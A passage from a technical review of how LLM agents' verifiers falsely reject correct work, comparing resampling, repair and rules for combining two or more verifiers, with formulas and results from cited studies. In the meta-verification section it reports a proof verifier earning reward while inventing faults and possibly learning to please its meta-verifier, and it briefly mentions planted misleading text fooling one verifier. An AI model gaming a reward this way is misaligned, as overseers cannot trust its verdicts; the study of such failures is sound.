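A tight limit makes false rejections more expensive, because the agent may run out of attempts after rejecting correct work. The result also depends on what the agent does when every attempt has failed. If it returns nothing, its chance of delivering a correct answer within M attempts is

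p(1 − r)/s × (1 − (1 − s)ᴹ)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses this formula to decide how much an agent should rely on its checker. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, a theory of what agents cost to run, instead consider an agent that keeps its last candidate. The chance that this agent delivers a wrong answer is

(1 − p)a × (1 − (1 − s)ᴹ)/s + (1 − s)ᴹ⁻¹ × (1 − p)(1 − a)

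The first term covers wrong answers that the checker accepts. The second, which Zhao and colleagues call "the price of the cap", covers wrong answers that the agent keeps because it has no attempts left. In both cases the average number of attempts is (1 − (1 − s)ᴹ)/s.

The table shows the chance of delivering a correct answer with p = 60% and a = 10%.

| Attempts allowed | No false rejections | 20% false rejections, returns nothing | 20% false rejections, keeps last candidate |
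|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% | 77% |
| 3 | 89% | 82% | 85% |
| 5 | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| No limit | 94% | 92% | 92% |

An agent that delivers its last candidate after the checker rejects it recovers some correct work that was falsely rejected, but it also delivers more wrong answers. If the checker made no false rejections, delivering that candidate would not change the chance of a correct answer, because every rejected candidate would be wrong.

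Iyengar measured the loss on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, using 22 attempts at each of 492 issues by a coding agent built on a 32-billion-parameter model. Another language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting only patches rated above 50% lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The checker had rejected about 23% of the correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to make up for them.

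Iyengar's planning method chooses the cut-off from a small labelled sample. It used no checker when the limit was one attempt, a lenient cut-off when it was two, and a stricter one from four attempts on. Across limits from 1 to 16 attempts, its choices came within 0.33 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight on average, while a fixed 50% cut-off fell 2.6 points short. This comparison treats a withheld patch as no better than a wrong one. A team that loses more from a wrong patch than from a withheld one might still want the checker on a single attempt.

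### Costs over a chain of steps

Small losses of accuracy add up when each step depends on the one before. Zhao and colleagues derive the exact cost for a chain of n steps in which the agent resamples each step until the checker accepts it. If a check costs c times as much as a call to the generator, the expected total, in generator calls, is

n(1 + c)/s

With ten steps, the earlier error rates and c = 1, false rejections raise the total from about 31 calls to about 38 and lower the chance that all ten accepted steps are correct from 52% to 45%.

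An agent can reduce the remaining errors by requiring several checks to accept each step. If three independent checks must all accept, the chance that ten steps are all correct rises from 45% to 99%. But any of the three checks can now falsely reject a correct step, so the agent needs an average of 3.3 attempts per step instead of 1.9. Without false rejections, it would need only 1.7.

Zhao and colleagues call this extra cost the false-reject penalty. Suppose an agent has to keep the chance of any error in the chain below a fixed level δ. A longer chain then needs more checks per step, and the number of generator calls grows roughly in proportion to

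n × (n/δ)ᵍ, where g = ln(1/(1 − r)) / ln((1 − r)/a)

If the checker makes no false rejections, g is 0 and doubling the chain's length doubles the number of calls. With r = 20% and a = 10%, g is 0.11 and doubling the length multiplies the number of calls by about 2.2. With r = 50%, the factor is about 2.7.

This law assumes that a checker's errors on the same candidate are independent. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's errors as a checker depended on the candidate. Repeating the check may therefore catch fewer wrong steps than the law predicts, and some correct steps may be rejected almost every time.

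Their tests support checking intermediate steps, but they don't measure the false-reject penalty. In one test, GPT-6 Astra solved chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next. Working step by step with a checker, it solved all 70 chains with every step correct. When it solved each chain in a single call, it got 65 of the 70 final answers right. The two methods also divided the work differently, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the checker alone.

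The other main test used 16 steps of arithmetic on very large numbers. GPT-6 Astra made an error on 4.9% of steps, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. When the agent checked its work after every fourth step and repeated all four after a rejection, only 1 of 100 chains failed. The average chain used the equivalent of 25.2 generator calls, exactly as the theory had predicted.

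For this check, a program combined the four steps of each segment into a single formula, which isn't possible for most tasks. If the check made no mistakes, the expected number of calls would be about 25.2. If it still caught every error but wrongly rejected 20% of correct segments at random, that number would rise by a quarter, to about 31.5, because each false rejection would make the agent repeat four correct steps.

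### When repair does more harm than good

Repair has an advantage over resampling when the rejected plan contains a small, fixable fault. If the plan has no fault, any substantial change risks creating one. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe this trade-off with four rates. Two are the checker's false rejection and false acceptance rates. The others describe the repairer:

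- α is the chance that a repair turns a wrong plan into a correct one.
- β is the chance that a repair turns a correct plan into a wrong one.

Let b be the probability that the current plan is correct, given what the checker has reported. One more repair fixes a wrong plan with probability (1 − b)α and breaks a correct one with probability bβ, so the expected gain is

(1 − b)α − bβ

The average gain from another repair is zero when b = α/(α + β). If b is lower, another repair helps on average, and if b is higher, the agent should keep its current plan. The checker's error rates don't change this threshold, but they determine how well the agent can tell whether the plan is above or below it.

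Wu and colleagues measured α and β on GSM8K, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B to write, check and repair the plans. In the stress test, they gave the repairer an altered copy of the problem and made its output more random, while the checker still received the original problem.

| Setting | Repair fixes a wrong plan (α) | Repair breaks a correct plan (β) | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.423 | 0.020 | 0.95 |
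| Stress test | 0.320 | 0.786 | 0.29 |

In the ordinary setting, the agent should stop repairing only when it is at least 95% sure that the plan is correct. In the stress test, the threshold is 29%.

For a plan that has just failed a single check, b is the share of rejections that are mistakes, which was 36% in the earlier example with 80 correct steps out of 100. Repair would still be worthwhile with the ordinary rates, but with the stress-test rates it would lower the chance of a correct result by about 8 percentage points. A better generator weakens the case for repair because more of the rejected work is correct.

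Whether repair beats resampling is a separate question. A fresh candidate is correct with probability p, whereas a repaired one is correct with probability

b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α

With p = 60%, r = 20% and a = 10%, a quarter of rejections are mistakes. A repaired candidate would be correct 56% of the time with the ordinary rates and 29% with the stress-test rates, compared with 60% for a fresh one. This comparison overstates the advantage of resampling if rejected candidates come mostly from hard problems, where a fresh candidate is also less likely to be correct.

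### A correct plan damaged by repair

In one GSM8K problem from the stress test, the first plan correctly divided 150 minutes into 15 ten-minute billing intervals and got $75. The checker judged each plan eight times and accepted this one only four times, short of a majority. The repairer had an altered copy of the problem, in which the charge applied every 17 minutes instead of every 10. It rewrote the plan to fit that copy and got $40. The checker, which still had the original problem, then accepted the wrong answer with six votes out of eight.

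The plan received more votes after it changed from correct to wrong, so an operator who tracked only acceptance would have recorded an improvement. Repair made a correct plan wrong at some point on 55% of the 500 problems in the stress test, and 24% of these damaging repairs won a majority of the votes.

The altered problem makes such damage far more common than usual. An agent could suffer similar damage if its repairer worked from an incomplete summary or an outdated version of the task, but the stress test can't show how often that happens.

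### What stopping in time achieves

Wu and colleagues built a stopping rule from this model. It uses the eight votes to estimate the probability that a plan is correct, and triggers a repair only if the expected gain is positive. The table compares it with simpler rules on the same 500 problems.

| Rule | Final plans that are correct | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Repair until a majority accepts | 69.0% | 0.92 |
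| Repair until at least 85% accept | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Always repair five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| Stop when the expected gain is no longer positive | 72.2% | 0.72 |

The stopping rule beat five forced repairs by 60.6 percentage points, but nearly all of that gain came from avoiding harmful repairs. Its lead over never repairing was only 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 4.8).

The table also shows how much a strict threshold can reduce accuracy when a rejection triggers a repair. Requiring 85% of the votes instead of a majority reduced the share of correct final plans by almost 13 points, because it sent more correct plans to a repairer that usually broke them. With resampling, a stricter threshold can improve accuracy but requires more attempts.

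In the ordinary setting, five forced repairs raised the share of correct plans from 74.0% to 87.5%, and the stopping rule reached 84.5%. Repair became less effective with each round, fixing about 42% of wrong plans in the first but only 3% in the fifth, probably because earlier rounds had already fixed the easy errors. A stopping point calculated from first-round rates can therefore allow too many repairs.

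A better checker reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. With a process reward model whose J was about 0.8, five forced repairs in the stress test cut the share of correct plans from 72.7% to 9.7%. We can learn little about the checker from that result alone, since forced repairs ignore its verdicts. But even when the stopping rule was given the true error rates, it ended with 66.3% of plans correct, which was worse than never repairing.

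The rule failed when Llama-3-8B wrote, checked and repaired the plans. As a checker, this model had a J of 0.03 and a false rejection rate of 61%, but calibration on unlabelled votes estimated that rate at 8%. The rule therefore treated rejections as strong evidence that plans were wrong and repaired many correct ones. With repair, 22.3% of the final plans were correct, compared with 80.3% without it. More data made the estimate worse, because the votes of a checker with J near 0 can't be used to tell which plans are correct.

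For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose that the agent keep its original plan unless a repaired version gets at least five more votes out of eight. With Llama-3-8B, this brought the share of correct plans back to 79.3%. In the ordinary Qwen2.5-3B setting, the share was 81.0%, below the 87.5% achieved with five repairs.

All of the language models in these experiments had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the measured values of α and β can't be used to predict the rates for current frontier models. A developer can estimate both rates by having the agent repair a few hundred plans whose correctness is known. The sample has to include correct plans, because β can't be estimated from repairs of wrong plans alone.

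## How the verdicts of two verifiers can be combined

A second verifier can catch a false rejection before the agent discards or rewrites the work, but only if the agent lets the second verdict overturn the first. When two verifiers disagree, there is no majority, so the agent needs a rule for resolving the disagreement. Adding a second verifier reduces false rejections under some rules and increases them under others.

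The rule for combining verdicts matters in larger panels too. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four judge models assessed two agents' customer-service conversations and split two against two on 27% of them. When ties counted as rejections, the panel's estimate of the gap between the agents on retail tasks was off by only 0.5 points, but when ties counted as acceptances, the estimate was 8.3 points too large.

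### Both must accept, or either suffices

Suppose that each verifier has a false rejection rate r and a false acceptance rate a, and that their errors are independent. If both must accept, a correct item passes only when neither verifier rejects it, and a wrong item passes only when both miss the fault:

false rejections = 1 − (1 − r)², false acceptances = a²

If either acceptance suffices, the pattern is reversed:

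false rejections = r², false acceptances = 1 − (1 − a)²

In this setup, the second verifier reviews only the items that the first rejected. If it accepts an item, the item stays. This follows the "either suffices" rule, under which one acceptance is enough, and the final verdicts are the same as if both verifiers had judged every item.

The table shows the results for r = 20% and a = 10%, and includes a majority vote of three such verifiers. The last column gives the chance that a viable ten-step path survives if the agent checks every step.

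| Rule | False rejections | False acceptances | J | Ten-step path survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 11% |
| Both must accept | 36% | 1% | 0.63 | 1% |
| Either suffices | 4% | 19% | 0.77 | 66% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 0.87 | 33% |

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared these rules in *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), a paper on how firms should choose projects. In what they call a hierarchy, two levels must both approve a project. In a polyarchy, if one reviewer rejects a project, another can still approve it. A hierarchy rejects more good projects than a polyarchy but accepts fewer bad ones.

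"Either suffices" has the higher J here only because these verifiers reject correct work (r) more often than they accept wrong work (a). Compared with a single verifier, "either suffices" raises J by (r − a) × J, and "both must accept" lowers it by the same amount. If r and a are equal, neither rule changes J, because the second verifier reduces one kind of error as much as it increases the other. If a is larger than r, "both must accept" has the higher J.

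When two verifiers must both accept, everything the first rejects stays rejected, so the second can only add to the false rejections. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that this holds however good the second verifier is, and whether or not the two verifiers' errors are independent. The software that the paper describes always requires both to accept, because its purpose is to keep bad work out.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that detect invented citations, shows how much the combination rule alone can change the error rates. It combined the same three sources under three rules. When all three sources had to confirm a citation, the tool rejected 72.9% of the valid citations and 83.5% of the invented ones. When a majority had to confirm it, the tool rejected 20.1% of the valid citations and 41.7% of the invented ones, and when one confirmation was enough, it rejected 4.9% and 25.1%.

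If the two verifiers have different false rejection rates, r² becomes the product of those rates, so a lenient second verifier removes more false rejections than a strict one. A strict program followed by a more lenient model is a natural pairing because the two can err in opposite directions, as they did in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026).

### Adding a third vote

A majority vote among three verifiers reduces both kinds of error because two correct verifiers can outvote a mistaken one. Its false rejection rate is 3r² − 2r³, and its false acceptance rate is 3a² − 2a³. *Theoria* (2026) tested ways of certifying solutions to problems. Requiring two methods to agree certified only 42–47% of the problems, and 95–96% of the certified solutions were correct. A majority vote certified 58.9%, and 93.6% of those were correct.

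In a majority vote of three verifiers, the agent needs to call the third only when the first two disagree, because otherwise the third can't change the result. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied this design with a person and an AI system as the first two judges and a second person as the tiebreaker. The design needed 28–44% fewer human judgments than a majority vote of three people, and it was more accurate when the AI was better than the average person.

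A tiebreaker can be slower and more reliable than the first two verifiers, for example a human expert. If the tiebreaker never made a mistake, the only remaining errors would be those that both verifiers made. In the example, that would leave 4% false rejections and 1% false acceptances, for a J of 0.95.

### Checking the stated fault

A second verifier can also judge the first verifier's criticism instead of the work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls this meta-verification. A model decides whether the faults the first verifier named are real and whether they justify its score. The paper introduced this step because a verifier trained only to score proofs correctly could earn full reward on a flawed proof while naming faults that did not exist.

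A meta-verifier that checks only the first verifier's stated objection has a narrower task than judging the whole item. When GPT-4 rejected correct graph colourings by citing connections that did not exist, a meta-verifier would only have had to look up whether the two named points were connected. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) build a full checker on this idea in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. One component searches a solution for possible errors, and a validator then classifies each as unreal, minor or substantial. The checker rejects the solution only if the validator confirms a substantial error.

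Raising more objections makes a real fault easier to catch, but it also gives the validator more chances to confirm an unfounded objection. If the validator has a 5% chance of wrongly confirming each unfounded objection, independently of the others, a correct solution has a 5% chance of rejection with one objection and about a 40% chance with ten. Nie and colleagues therefore have the validator judge each objection 16 times, and choose the share of votes needed for rejection based on how it affects valid solutions.

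Meta-verification can also release wrong work that the first checker rejected for a bad reason. Suppose the meta-verifier upholds 90% of real faults and 20% of invented ones. If the first checker always names a real fault in wrong work, false rejections are 4% and false acceptances are 19%, the same as for "either suffices". If 30% of its criticisms of wrong work name only an invented fault, false acceptances rise to 38%. GPT-4o-mini often gave such criticisms in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

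To reduce this risk when labeling proofs automatically, Shao and colleagues collect several independent criticisms of each proof. A criticism counts as valid only if a majority of meta-checks confirm it. A proof gets the lowest score any criticism gave it if enough of the criticisms with that score are valid, and full marks if no criticism is valid. They discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

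### When both verifiers make the same mistake

A second verifier helps most when its errors are independent of the first's, in which case the false rejection rate falls from 20% to 4%. If the second verifier also rejects 60% of the correct items that the first wrongly rejected, the rate falls only to 12% (0.2 × 0.6), and a ten-step viable path survives 28% of the time instead of 66%.

The next table assumes that false acceptances overlap to the same degree, so the second verifier also accepts 60% of the wrong items that the first accepted.

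| Rule, with overlapping errors | False rejections | False acceptances | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Both must accept | 28% | 6% | 0.66 |
| Either suffices | 12% | 14% | 0.74 |
| Majority of three | about 18% | about 9% | about 0.73 |

The overlap pulls every rule back toward the single checker. If the two verifiers always made the same mistakes, the second would change nothing.

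The overlap between pairs of verifiers doesn't determine how often all three err together, so the majority figures need a further assumption. Without one, the false rejection rate could be anywhere from 12% to 28%. The table uses a beta distribution to model how error rates vary from item to item, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) does.

Han's analysis also explains why the second verifier does worse than its average error rate suggests. In a series of checks that must all accept, the only wrong answers that reach the later checks are those the earlier ones mistakenly accepted. A second verifier that reviews rejections has a similar problem, because the only correct answers it receives are those the first verifier mistakenly rejected.

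Several things can make errors overlap:

- **Shared training.** Models that learned from similar data may have the same blind spots, and a second call to the same model is the extreme case. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) had one model check each solution three times and calculated that errors shrink exponentially with independent checks. But Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found that repeated verdicts from one model were close to copies. Changing the family helps only partly: Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven families were worth about two independent votes.
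- **The same prompt.** Two verifiers with the *Flow-of-Options* prompt could both reject a step that legitimately combines two models.
- **The same missing evidence.** A second model given the same few messages as the retail verifier described earlier would also have no record of an exchange made before them.
- **Sight of the first verdict.** A model that reads "rejected" may look for reasons to agree. The evidence for this is indirect. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the recorded outcomes of similar past cases shifted a model's own decisions by about 16 points when a quarter of those outcomes were wrong. Berger and colleagues note that early opinions sway later ones when people judge in sequence.

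When the second verifier simply rechecks the agent's work, it is easy to hide the first verdict from it. This isn't possible in meta-verification, because the second verifier has to judge the first one's criticism.

Han advises changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind. One of the tools in *HALLMARK* notes when no source has a citation, but it also uses a second kind of evidence, records that contradict the citation. It caught 82.0% of the invented citations and rejected 5.1% of the valid ones. Rejecting a citation only when all three sources lacked it caught 25.1% at almost the same false rejection rate.

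A developer can measure the overlap with a set of items known to be correct. If both verifiers have the false rejection rate r, and q is the share of items that both reject, the correlation of their errors is

(q − r²) / (r(1 − r))

In the example it is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5. Han uses the same formula for false acceptances and shows that two verdicts per item are enough to estimate it.

### Counting the extra calls

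A second look costs one extra call for each item that the first checker rejects. If a share p of the candidates is correct, that share is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − a)

With p = 70%, this is 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41 extra calls per candidate. When both must accept, the second verifier reviews only the items the first accepted, which takes 0.59 extra calls. A full majority vote takes two extra calls, or about 1.28 if the third vote is taken only when the first two disagree.

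A second look takes fewer extra calls as the generator improves. With p = 95%, it takes 0.24 extra calls per candidate, and 81% of the reviewed rejections are false. On a hard problem with p = 10%, it takes 0.83 extra calls per candidate, and about one in 40 of the reviewed rejections is false.

### Matching the rule to the costs

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, treat the number of approvals required as something to optimise, given the cost of each error and of the reviews. Li and Hai apply this to language models. Leaving aside the cost of the calls, the best rule is the one that minimises

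false rejection rate + κ × false acceptance rate

Here κ is the number of wrong candidates per correct one, multiplied by the harm of a false acceptance relative to that of a false rejection. With the independent error rates above, "either suffices" is better than "both must accept" when κ is below about 1.8. If 70% of the candidates are correct, "either suffices" is better as long as a false acceptance is no more than about four times as harmful as a false rejection. If only 10% are correct, a false acceptance must be less than a fifth as harmful, because there are many more wrong candidates to accept.

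A majority vote of three works best over a wide middle range. At p = 70%, it has the lowest loss when a false acceptance is between about 0.9 and 33 times as bad as a false rejection. The advantage shrinks when the verifiers' errors overlap, and the majority vote also needs more calls.

Li and Hai compared rules for combining verdicts from 28 models in four kinds of task. A simple majority gave an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Setting the number of required approvals according to the loss from each kind of error, while assuming that errors were independent, reduced the average to 52.50. Accounting for the measured overlap in errors reduced it further, to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from weighing the losses, which a developer can do without a detailed model of shared errors.

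The consequences of errors favour "either suffices" when the agent runs and scores whatever it accepts, as *Flow-of-Options* does. A false acceptance then usually wastes one run, while a false rejection can permanently lose the best path. Out of 100 candidates, 70 correct, a second check saves about 11 correct ones and lets through about 3 more wrong ones. With the overlapping errors, it saves about 6 and lets through about 1. Wasted runs matter more if each run takes days or the agent has only a few left.

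Early screening by people has the same structure. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) describes a language model that screened out more than half of the proposals that a selection committee later chose. Reviewers could still have rejected weak proposals that passed the screen, but they would never have seen the good ones it removed.

When valid solutions are rare and too valuable to lose, Nie and colleagues instead set a limit on false rejections, such as 5%, and then reject as many wrong solutions as they can within that limit. They therefore don't have to assign a value to a lost discovery.

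For an action that the agent can't undo, such as sending a refund, "either suffices" is usually the wrong rule. It nearly doubles the false acceptance rate in the example, from 10% to 19%, and lets someone who plants misleading text in the agent's input succeed by fooling only one of the two verifiers. Requiring both to accept adds few attempts if the agent can draw a new candidate after each rejection. At p = 70%, the agent needs 2.2 attempts on average, compared with 1.7 for a single verifier, and the share of accepted actions that are wrong falls from 5% to 0.7%. If there is only one possible action, the agent can't make up for a false rejection by drawing again, and a person may have to settle the disagreement.

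## Evidence on whether a second verifier reduces false rejections

*Flow-of-Options* proposed adding a second evaluator to the consistency checker in an agent's search. None of the closest experiments adds a second evaluator to such a checker and counts the viable paths it saves. The most relevant ones give rejected work to a second model and compare its verdicts with human judgments. The second model recovers a good part of the wrongly rejected work but also accepts some faulty work. Studies of meta-verification and of checkers from other model families provide less direct evidence on false rejections.

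### Second looks at a program's rejections

A second check is easiest to study when the first checker is a program that compares a final answer with a reference answer, because such programs often reject correct answers for their form. In *TinyV*, the source of the audit of 226,000 rejected responses mentioned earlier, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined Prime Verifier, a widely used program of this kind. They counted a rejection as false only if two language models both judged the response correct. They inspected 200 of these cases by hand and disagreed with the models' judgment in one. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in an answer. In one example, the reference answer was "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and the model had answered "stopped".

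Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 examples to catch Prime Verifier's false rejections. TinyV runs only after Prime Verifier has rejected a response, and it can overturn the rejection. Its input is the question, the reference answer and the response.

The researchers tested the pair as a source of rewards for training other models. The model being trained attempts each problem eight times, and training reinforces the attempts the checker accepts. If the checker rejects all eight, the model learns nothing from that problem. Early in one run with Prime Verifier alone, the verifier rejected every attempt at half of the problems, but according to language-model labels, 35% of the problems had no correct attempt.

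The table shows the accuracy of two models after training with each checker.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, program alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, program alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

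Most of the benefit appears on HardVerify-Math, which the researchers built from 250 questions whose correct answers Prime Verifier tends to reject. On the other tests, the differences are smaller, and two of the six are negative. But Prime Verifier also graded those tests, so it may have missed improvements in answers it can't read.

TinyV added only about 6% to the compute used for training. A version that reasoned before giving its verdict produced similar results but took 54 hours instead of 19. These results are good evidence for using a second verifier in training, but they measure the trained models rather than the verdicts, so they don't show how many wrong answers TinyV accepted.

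In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, a strict program and a second verifier, GPT-5.5, separately graded 997 responses to mathematics problems, both with access to the reference answers. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 of the 829 responses that the program rejected, and rejected only one that the program accepted.

One of the researchers then examined 40 of the 127 disagreements without seeing the verdicts. The blinding was weak because the two graders always disagreed in the same direction. Six of the responses ended before giving an answer, which left 34 to judge.

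| Why the program rejected the response | Disagreements | Examined | Program was wrong | GPT-5.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could not read the answer | 75 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| The response had no marked final answer | 35 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| It judged the answer different from the reference | 17 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When the results are scaled up to all 127 disagreements, the program was wrong in about 68% of them. The share of correct responses may be lower, because the 68% includes cases where the reference answer itself was defective. The 34 included six such cases.

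If GPT-5.5 could overturn any rejection, it would correct about 87 wrong verdicts and reverse about 40 right ones. If it reviewed only the answers that the program couldn't read, it would correct about 72 and wrongly reverse about 3. Most of its errors came from accepting responses that broke off partway, based on the reasoning up to that point. The sample is small, but a developer could easily make the same comparison by recording why the first checker rejected each item.

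The researchers kept the strict program for their own experiments because they were comparing kinds of help for a solver, and a judge that credited unfinished work would have favoured whichever kind produced longer partial solutions. The program also gives the same verdict every time.

Both studies had reference answers, so the second verifier only had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. It has even less to do when an answer can be written in only a few ways. For example, GPT-5.5 and the program disagreed on only two of 299 responses to AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers. An agent choosing between plans usually has no reference answer, so its second verifier has to judge the plan itself.

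### Second looks at a language model's rejections

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) comes closer to the agent's situation, because both checkers were language models and neither had a reference answer. GPT-5.4 answered 160 medical questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims, compared them with passages from European treatment guidelines, and marked each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims. The researchers tested four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times.

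All 606 first-round refutations were reviewed by hand, and a physician confirmed the claims labelled as real errors. Only 284 claims, or 47%, contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 were consistent with the guidelines and had been falsely rejected. Of the rest, 50 were correct according to another source and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines.

GPT-5.4 then judged the same 606 claims, using the same prompt and passages as GPT-4.1-mini. It repeated 113 of GPT-4.1-mini's 235 false rejections but not the other 122. It also did not repeat 50 of the 284 correct refutations.

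The researchers didn't feed these verdicts back into the system, but the published counts show what effect a second verifier would have had. That effect depends on how the system treats claims that GPT-5.4 labels unverifiable. A cautious rule would overturn a refutation only if GPT-5.4 labels the claim supported, while a lenient rule would overturn it unless GPT-5.4 also refutes the claim.

| Rule | False rejections overturned (of 235) | Real errors let through (of 284) | Remaining refutations that are real errors |
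|---|---|---|---|
| No second look | 0 | 0 | 47% |
| Overturn if GPT-5.4 finds support | 72 | 13 | 53% |
| Overturn unless GPT-5.4 also refutes | 122 | 50 | 61% |

The cautious rule recovers more than five correct claims for each error it lets through. Moving to the lenient rule recovers 50 more correct claims but lets through 37 more errors. That tradeoff would be poor for medical advice but could be good for an agent that tests whatever it accepts.

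The two models' mistakes overlapped heavily. In a sample of 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, GPT-5.4 refuted 11, and the physician judged eight of those claims correct. GPT-5.4 therefore wrongly refuted about 3% of the correct claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, compared with 48% of the correct claims that GPT-4.1-mini had refuted. If the models' errors had been independent, the lenient second look would have removed nearly all of the false rejections instead of about half.

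The 235 false rejections involve only 75 distinct claims, so these percentages are less certain than the counts suggest. Both checkers were OpenAI models, so the experiment didn't test cross-family verification. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers. If it favoured its own claims, it would have overturned more false rejections but also let through more real errors.

GPT-4.1-mini's false rejection rate was low. Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the 14,274 claims it accepted were correct, which would mean it refuted only about 2% of correct claims. Most of the claims it refuted were still not real errors, because correct claims were so common, as in the earlier example with the improved generator.

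Of the 75 correct claims that GPT-4.1-mini refuted, 15 became wrong when GPT-5.4 rewrote them. A second check by GPT-5.4 before rewriting could have prevented some harmful rewrites, because GPT-5.4 would not have repeated 20 of the 44 refutations that led to them.

Checking claims against evidence from several search methods worked about as well as changing the model. GPT-4.1-mini refuted 59 distinct claims that were real errors and 75 that were correct with at least one of the four search methods. Requiring a refutation with at least three methods would have caught 38 of those errors and reduced the false rejections to 26. It would have avoided 49 false rejections but missed 21 errors, a ratio close to the lenient rule's. This approach needs no second model, but it requires several searches and checks for every claim.

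GPT-4.1-mini's task resembles the consistency check in *Flow-of-Options*, since both look for a contradiction between one statement and several others. Suppose a second evaluator there also overturned 52% of false rejections. In the 16-walk example, the chance of trying the best walk would change as follows:

| First checker's treatment of the best walk | No second look | With second look |
|---|---|---|
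| Rejects it 20% of the time | 54% | 58% |
| Always rejects it; second verdict varies between draws | 0% | 39% |
| Always rejects it; second verdict is always the same | 0% | 32% |

A second evaluator helps only a little with random errors, because the agent can often draw the walk again anyway. It would help most with systematic errors, but a similar model may be most likely to repeat those. The 52% figure comes from a different task, so the table is only an illustration.

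### Checking whether the objections are real

Meta-verification has a clear effect on the quality of the first checker's objections. Whether it reduces false rejections is much less clear.

Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The closer the verifier's score was to the expert's, the more reward it earned. Because this reward didn't discourage invented faults, the experts also rated the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers used those ratings to train a meta-verifier. They then continued training the verifier with the reward

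format × score accuracy × quality of the analysis

The verifier's reward is a product of terms that include a format term and a quality rating from the meta-verifier. The format term is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives the right score for an invented reason can therefore lose its whole reward.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. False acceptances could have replaced some false rejections without changing that accuracy, but the verdicts did not improve overall. This isn't surprising, since the researchers were trying to correct cases in which the verifier rightly marked down a flawed proof but invented its objections.

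The rise in quality may also be partly an artefact. The meta-verifier that rated the analyses had supplied the reward during training, so the verifier could have learned to write analyses that this particular meta-verifier rates highly. Even so, more accurate objections would help an agent that repairs rejected work, because it would spend less effort fixing faults that don't exist.

Shao and colleagues used meta-verification in place of human labelling in their last two rounds of training. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they do not separately report how often the system marked down sound proofs.

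For the hardest competition problems, the same laboratory's search generated and revised proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early only if a proof passed all 64 checks by the model. This is close to the opposite of a second look, because a single rejection was enough to keep a proof from ending the search early. If each check independently had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, the proof would pass all 64 only 53% of the time, and at 5% it would pass only 4% of the time. The proofs of the fully solved problems did pass all 64 checks, so the model must rarely have rejected those proofs. But the search could produce hundreds of revised proofs per round and needed only one to pass, which makes such a strict rule much more practical.

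*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) reports a larger effect, with verifiers inventing faults 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% of the time with it. CAPE is a method for training models to follow explicit requirements, and it uses the same three-part reward. These figures come without a sample size, an explanation of how invented faults were identified, or a definition of the rate, which could refer to individual objections or to whole analyses.

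If the 4% figure refers to objections, and the meta-verifier discarded only invented ones, it would have had to remove about four fifths of those. That would be impressive, but we still couldn't calculate a false rejection rate from it, because the invented faults could have been in criticisms of work that was wrong anyway. Ball also developed the method, and the two figures are weak evidence without more detail.

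### Using a checker from another family

Lu and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison of self-checks with checks by other models, covering 37 models and nine sets of problems that range from Sudoku and mathematics to factual knowledge. The main comparison uses 21 models that were trained further after learning to predict text. It measures how much checking improves accuracy, which the researchers call verifier gain.

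Cross-family checks produced the largest gains and self-checks the smallest. In a test of whether verifier gain predicts real improvements, 12 models solved problems and checked one another's answers, with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with higher verifier gain improved more.
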